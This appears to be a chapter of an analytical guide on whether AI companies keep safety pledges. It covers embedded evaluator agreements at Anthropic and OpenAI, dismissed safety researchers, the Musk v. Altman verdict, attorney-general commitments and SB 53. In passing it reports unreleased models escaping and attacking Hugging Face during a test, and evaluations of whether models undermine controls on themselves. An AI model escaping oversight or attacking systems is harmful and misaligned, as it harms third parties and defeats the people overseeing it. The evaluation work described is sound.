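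An unpaid evaluator can therefore still have a reason to be gentle if it wants to be invited back. One way to check is to look for unwelcome findings it has already published. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR its widest access five months later, which reflects well on both.

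Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is a harder case. Since December 2025, the two companies have run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The companies' press releases didn't mention the conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment.

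Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet this standard, because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, which gives it an obvious reason not to report that Claude is dangerous. Anthropic does acknowledge that nobody has settled how evaluators should be funded, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would fund themselves. Someone relying on these evaluators should give Accenture's favourable findings much less weight than METR's, and its unfavourable findings at least as much.

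The other terms determine how much evaluators can see and publish. A company can restrict which questions they ask, which records they see, whom they talk to and what evidence they publish, and it can often give a defensible reason. The details it considers its most valuable secrets may also be the ones that show how risky a model is.

The most important term for an evaluator to insist on is the freedom to say what the company withheld. Without it, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or the company removed the report's worst pages. This freedom does little harm to an honest company, because the withheld information itself stays secret. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra, the two had agreed on five business days, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. The public knows this only because SecureBio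 was free to publish it.

### Anthropic's terms

In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and CNA published Reuters' account of them.

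Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what the company removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks, though a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

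METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

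Amodei pledged to have evaluators who could observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. The terms for METR come close to this, except that the architecture is off limits, so METR can't fully examine how the models are built and deployed. Anthropic agreed the terms in under five weeks, and METR's reports should help readers judge whether it keeps to them.

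### METR's first reports from inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two reports based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. They give a good idea of what such access can produce, but they don't count as fulfilling the September pledge. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that the work began well before the pledge and is separate from it, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

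For the first report, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of this. Readers can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

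McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding some details, but it is convenient, because almost any useful fact about how a leading company trains its models could help a competitor. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

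The second report checks a public claim by Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

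Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out a doubt the company had recorded internally, and a reader comparing every published version of the report would not have found it. The review can't show why Anthropic left the doubt out, and someone may just have been summarising. But a company has an incentive to believe that it is just short of a threshold, as Karnofsky said about Anthropic's old policy, and here the evidence was close enough for that incentive to matter.

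Readers can also use the redactions to test the October terms. The categories Anthropic has named include customer data, legal advice and model architecture, but it said most of November's redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. If METR's first report under the new terms is missing as much evidence for the same reason, the categories aren't as narrow as Anthropic said.

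### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and payment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months, paid | Only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
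| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Paid | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Unpaid | Less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks from early December, unpaid | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

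Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) gives the details of payment and notes that METR and Transluce may accept free computing. Goodfire's work is valuable, but it is more like a contractor's than an inspector's. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down. An assessor looking for independent evidence about OpenAI's pledges should expect it from the other three.

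Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo needs that right because the limits are considerable. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

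The rules also limit when Apollo can publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a manager switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if it can confirm the claim independently, for instance from the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

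OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and readers could take a rumour for a finding once Apollo had published it. But the rule also gives the company control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo's right to report refusals partly remedies this, because although one refusal might mean that the employee was wrong, six in one report would suggest that OpenAI was hiding something.

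Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, can request redactions and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes there. The committee could therefore learn about a problem in an unreleased model without the public hearing of it, and outsiders would have to rely on the committee's members to act.

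### Do these terms match what Altman promised?

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives her criticisms and OpenAI's replies.

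| Term | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Roughly what its own risk assessment teams have, with three exclusions | Selected models and records, and no Slack, according to Von Arx | Assessors get "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information with METR | Apollo can talk to people OpenAI has approved, and may need an attestation to publish what they say | Assessors can ask for other people, and there is a process for getting statements |
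| Publication | No veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, but Transluce can't cover internal-only models | Assessors can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Redactions | Defined categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | The board's safety committee gets the full reports |

OpenAI adds that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The accord requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI has probably complied. But Altman's pledge was stronger. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge, and he fears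 the company is retreating from it. He also thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is letting good evaluators in at all when nobody was forcing it to.

Mother Jones goes further, arguing that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what the assessors examine. That standard would also rule out METR's work at Anthropic, where the company drew the boundaries too. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

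The most persuasive evidence comes from Transluce, which accepted OpenAI's terms and has no reason to belittle them, yet states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. On that basis, OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge by the end of November. It hadn't definitively broken the pledge either, because Altman set no deadline and OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027. If the later agreements still restrict assessors to approved staff and selected records, it will be fair to call the pledge broken.

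Altman may well have meant what he said. He made the pledge on the same day as Amodei, apparently in response to him, and probably no one at OpenAI had yet worked out what an outsider with employee-like access would be allowed to read. As with the 20% of computing power, OpenAI seems to have announced something attractive before deciding what it would involve. Anyone who plans to rely on Altman's next pledge should wait until it is in a contract.

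### Standards for an audit

The field has no agreed standard for embedded evaluations, as OpenAI says, but OpenAI did have proposals to work from. On 14 October METR published recommendations for how developers could work with it to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, evaluators would also have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's alignment assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI therefore had a detailed proposal for employee-like access and agreed to less, at least for the first phase.

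AEF-1, the voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is less demanding. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about how an evaluation took place and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Its main benefit is making different evaluations easier to compare. Transluce will use it to document its pilot. This is a good sign, though not an independent one, because Transluce's head of governance also chairs the forum.

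The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on how to audit AI companies, has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide. Its four levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. This helps in judging pledges because "independently audited" could describe either extreme. A six-week review of a handful of models, using records the company selected, belongs near the bottom of this scale. It might be enough to support a claim the company has little reason to fake, but not one on which a trillion-dollar share sale depends.

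These standards are voluntary, and evaluators have little power to insist on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the company can then invite a less demanding one. So when a company announces an evaluator, it is worth asking which others it approached and why any declined.

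### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Staff can see things that evaluators didn't think to ask about. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots", so restrictions on talking to them matter a lot. Staff decide whether to speak partly based on what happened to people who spoke before them.

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

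Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers state that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. All three believe OpenAI actually fired them for advocating for safety.

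OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In the full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI praised the three for challenging ideas and said that it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI did not describe the further breach and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not say whether it had told the researchers what it was.

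Some of the evidence supports OpenAI's account. All three researchers had publicly criticised the industry or the company and kept their jobs for a time. Korbak had even posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. It would be odd for a company to tolerate such posts and then invent an offence. But OpenAI has offered no evidence for its accusation, and privacy is a weaker reason for silence now that the researchers have discussed the case in public. Both accounts could also be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive material that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

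Outsiders can't tell from the statements whether the dismissals were justified. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask an outside lawyer to read the investigation file and report whether the evidence supported dismissal, without revealing the information involved. If OpenAI refused such a review, the researchers' account would become more believable.

Korbak also predicted that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Within six weeks OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, so the strongest form of his prediction was wrong. After seeing the terms, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

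Whoever is right about the dismissals, they make employees' silence harder to interpret. An OpenAI employee thinking of contacting Apollo now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside evaluators, and that Apollo would have to tell the company. If few employees come forward, the rest may have nothing to report, or they may be afraid.

In one earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the team, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it wasn't clear what they were supposed to have leaked. That June, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that his alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. Companies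 with valuable secrets dismiss people who leak them, so two cases don't establish a habit of punishing safety staff.

### Who may speak, and what it means when people leave

A company can use contracts to silence staff without dismissing anyone. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, he hadn't known about the clause, and OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

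An assessor should ask the company for its standard exit agreement, which may forbid criticism, before treating the absence of complaints from former staff as reassuring. Former staff who speak out when they expect to lose money by it deserve extra attention. Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement, when he still thought this would cost him his shares. He was very probably sincere, though his opinions about AI could still be wrong.

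Legal protection for whistleblowers has gaps too. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can deal with it. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes the same concern there could have less protection than one who takes it to the government, unless the company has promised otherwise. Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR would be worth more if it came with a written promise not to punish anyone for doing so.

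Resignations are even harder to interpret than dismissals. People leave for money, for a rival or because they are exhausted, and those who object to a company's conduct often stay to change it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in early September, saying that he didn't want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. His departure is evidence that he thinks the race is dangerous, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because Anthropic never promised to stay out of the race to build advanced AI.

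Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 was more informative. He was in a position to know how much computing power his team received, his complaint concerned a particular pledge, and Kahn could look for other people to confirm it. A resignation letter like this is a good reason to re-examine a company's record, but if a letter only expresses alarm, it makes sense to call the writer and ask what happened.

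## Find out who can enforce the pledge

An employee who sees her company break a pledge can say so publicly, but she usually can't make the company keep it. That takes someone with the right to sue or impose a fine. Before relying on a pledge, it helps to ask who that would be, what they would have to prove, how long they would have to act, and what the pledge's maker would lose. Nobody can take the signatories of the White House accord to court for ignoring it, for example, or Anthropic's founders for breaking their revocable 80% pledge.

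### Musk v. Altman

In August 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California. He claimed that they had diverted money given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and unfairly profited from it (unjust enrichment). He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its investments. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said that Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't have sole control of the company.

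Musk had no signed commitment to rely on. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the court would first have had to decide whether the founders' early communications with him had created a charitable trust, and then whether OpenAI's restructuring had violated it. Musk wanted the court to redirect $150 billion to charity, remove Altman and undo the restructuring.

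The court never reached those questions. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The title of Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) suggests that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

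The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk therefore needed his first claim to date from August 2021 or later, and his second from August 2022 or later. He argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when his direct donations stopped, and to 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary. Before trial, Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case over the time limits, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

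So the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promises. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" because the jury had concluded that Musk waited too long to sue. The jury did reject Musk's timeline, but the timeline has no bearing on what the founders promised in 2015.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would be difficult because the dispute over timing was factual and a lot of evidence supported the jury's answer. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes a different appeal, by Musk's company xAI in a case about trade secrets. The court's records for the case itself are the best place to check whether the May ruling is final.

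Time limits are especially a problem when a pledge weakens gradually. Suppose a donor gives money in 2026 to a laboratory that promises to publish its research. The laboratory opens a commercial arm in 2027, delays some papers in 2029 and stops publishing in 2031. If a court decides that the breach began in 2027, a three-year limit runs out in 2030, a year before the laboratory stops publishing. A donor should ask for a written commitment at the start, and write to the laboratory's board at the first sign of a change.

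Even a failed lawsuit can produce evidence about sincerity, because courts can make people hand over documents and testify under oath. Musk's lawyers obtained a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The journal is a rare record of a founder's private thoughts, though people use journals to write down doubts and temptations as well as plans.

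### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

A state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can act for a charity's beneficiaries without having donated to it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". OpenAI originally proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

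In exchange for not objecting to this, both officials obtained a list of commitments in October 2025. The most important ones for safety are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.
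- Within a year, the nonprofit's board must include a second director, besides the committee's chair, who doesn't sit on the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

OpenAI can't edit the promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) as it can edit a safety framework. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it.

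The agreement sets no penalties, though. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta would have to ask a judge to order the company to comply, or argue that OpenAI had obtained his consent on false terms. The agreement also lets the board of OpenAI's nonprofit give up its special class of shares, which would end the nonprofit's control of the company. Only Bonta and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement, so a worried employee or customer would have to persuade Bonta to act. His office has shown some willingness to do so. It is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard for the agreement's first year.

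### Did OpenAI keep to the conditions?

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five, partly compliant with one and potentially noncompliant with three. It called one uncertain, and two weren't due. It presumed OpenAI was complying with the other eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. Outsiders could therefore confirm compliance with only a quarter of the promises, even though OpenAI had made them to law enforcement officials. The attorneys general may know more, since OpenAI's senior people have to be available to meet them regularly, but nothing from those meetings is public.

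The committee's power to stop releases is one of the five. When OpenAI restructured, a critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its questions had held up other releases, and that the company hadn't resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does something, because he was under oath. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so the two requests could have been major interventions or requests for a few days to finish paperwork.

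Not For Private Gain also doubts that a committee of part-time directors can supervise a company of OpenAI's size, and found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. It isn't clear whether anyone told the committee about the escapes that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

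The review cites this incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI's directors considered only the mission. It would be very hard to prove that they considered anything else. The duty binds directors, but the responders were employees, and a bad safety decision doesn't show that anyone made it for money. An attorney general would need minutes or messages in which directors weighed the cost of stopping. The condition about the second director is much easier to check because it specifies a date and a number.

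OpenAI met the condition, at least on the more generous reading. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. He attends meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment satisfied the condition but objects that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

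California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, but Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed it. Read literally, the text seems to mean that someone already on both boards should have left the company's. Delaware's published summary requires only two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and OpenAI now has them. Calling the California mismatch a breach would be petty, since Christiano is probably more independent than a director who had just left the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also writes that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

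The apparent lack of an annual report is a worse sign. OpenAI hadn't published one when Not For Private Gain finished its review in early September, and later news coverage doesn't indicate that one has appeared, though OpenAI could have posted it without attracting attention. "At least annually" most naturally means within a year of the restructuring, which would be late October 2026, but OpenAI could argue that the agreement sets no date for the first report. Until somebody finds the report, OpenAI's record should list it as "apparently overdue". A letter to the company or to Bonta's office should settle the question.

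For comparison, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings and ends with comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is a self-assessment and its foreword opens with achievements, but it gives readers claims to check. The most useful disclosures from OpenAI would be the dates of the committee's two requests and what happened after each.

Anthropic's mission is harder to enforce than OpenAI's because Anthropic has no controlling charity for an attorney general to supervise. Its incorporation papers, quoted in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), give its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit. If the company is listed, they need to hold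 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing has therefore made such a suit possible for many more people, but few investors are likely to sue a company for putting profit ahead of its purpose.

### When a safety framework becomes a legal duty

Lawmakers have begun to make developers follow their own safety frameworks. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the European Union, developers must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to do so.

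| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| What they must show | The developer didn't publish or follow its framework, or misrepresented its compliance | Much the same | The developer of a high-risk general model broke the AI Act |
| If the framework changes | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Keep a changelog explaining how and why |
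| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The rule on changes addresses part of the problem that Zhu found. When xAI deleted its honesty threshold in June 2026, it published no explanation. If that framework is the one xAI relies on under SB 53, the company should have published its reasons within 30 days, and an assessor can ask for them. But under these laws a developer can still weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

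The penalties also differ enormously. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could earn $50 million by releasing a model a month early, without the safeguards in its framework. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the fine were certain. The European maximum would be $600 million, so a one-in-ten chance of paying it would cost $60 million on average, more than the company would gain. California could fine the company for several violations, and the publicity would hurt too, but Gallagher seems right that $1 million means little to a company valued at hundreds of billions.

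Gallagher also points out that these laws largely leave it to the companies to decide what their frameworks say and to check compliance. The state laws could also disappear, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws. It did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of SB 53. The watchdog alleged that OpenAI broke the law as well as its promise when it released the model in February 2026 without safeguards that its own framework required.

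OpenAI disputes this. It says the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. However, according to Gallagher, OpenAI says in the introduction to its own safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", then acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

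Under OpenAI's reading, the company might also never have to switch the safeguards on, because they would apply only to models with an ability that it can't reliably measure. People who wrote a safety policy in earnest would more likely have wanted safeguards when they couldn't tell whether a model had the ability. Still, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework required, and judges are reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. An assessor needs less certainty, and can conclude that OpenAI probably fell short of its framework while doubting that California would win in court.

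If people disagree about what a developer's safety framework requires, no independent body can settle the dispute before the model goes on sale. A developer that wants people to trust its framework could name an outside arbiter and agree to hold back the model until the arbiter decides.

### One policy for the public, another for the regulator

Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to narrow it. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain compares this framework with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect as a voluntary policy.

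| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the "Critical" level | Stop further development | No such promise |
| Outside testing | Work with third parties on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the danger | A named internal group, the Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |
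| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The last difference has been especially important since July 2026, when unreleased models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The company's most detailed promises about unreleased models are in the document it can't be fined for breaking.

Anthropic did something similar before OpenAI. It had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic said at the time that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from that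 policy, and it needed nobody's permission because the policy was voluntary.

### The case for narrower promises

A short, binding document can still be more useful than a long, voluntary one. Suppose a company makes 20 promises in a voluntary framework and will probably keep half of them, but nobody knows which half. In a binding framework, it makes eight and will almost certainly keep them all. The company would probably keep more promises under the voluntary framework, but a hospital or government that needs one particular safeguard can rely on the promises in the binding one.

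Making every aspiration legally binding might also lead companies to publish fewer of them. If OpenAI could be fined for breaking any commitment in its Preparedness Framework, it would probably delete the ones it wasn't sure it could keep. With two documents, the public gets a minimum that the state can enforce and a fuller statement of what the company hopes to do. According to Gallagher, the commentator Dean Ball thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for prescribing little, because the technology is changing too fast for officials to know the best standards.

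This defence works only if the company keeps following the voluntary document, and OpenAI's record on that is mixed. It paused some training when its Astra model approached the Critical level, as the Preparedness Framework would suggest. But the framework also says that OpenAI will review it at least once a year, and by early September 2026 the latest version was still the one from April 2025. OpenAI had meant to specify the safeguards for Critical models before it had such a model. In August it announced that it would update the framework, but it had not done so when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. It therefore had to decide on the safeguards under pressure, with a commercially important model waiting.

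Gallagher also objects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it passed, because Anthropic wrote the framework to be easy to pass. The article proposes that somebody else write the minimum standards, as in American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes them and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI itself wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack to support stronger rules under SB 53, including independent audits and shutdown controls.

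An assessor can compare a company's binding document with its voluntary one and list every promise that appears only in the voluntary one. A company may leave a promise out of the binding document because the law doesn't require it, so an omission isn't proof of insincerity. But the list shows which promises the company preferred not to make under penalty, and those deserve less trust than the rest. If a company says it omitted a promise only because the law didn't require it, an assessor can ask whether it would add the promise to the binding document voluntarily.

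### Deceptive statements and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that no AI law covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main American statute on deceptive business practices, has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive, so a company could lose such a case over a sincere pledge.

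Many pledges to AI safety wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's 20% pledge would be a difficult case for the FTC, because few people choose a chatbot based on how much computing power its maker spends on alignment research. A promise that a product protects teenagers would be a much easier case, because parents rely on it. Vague claims are the hardest to enforce, because courts usually treat them as puffery.

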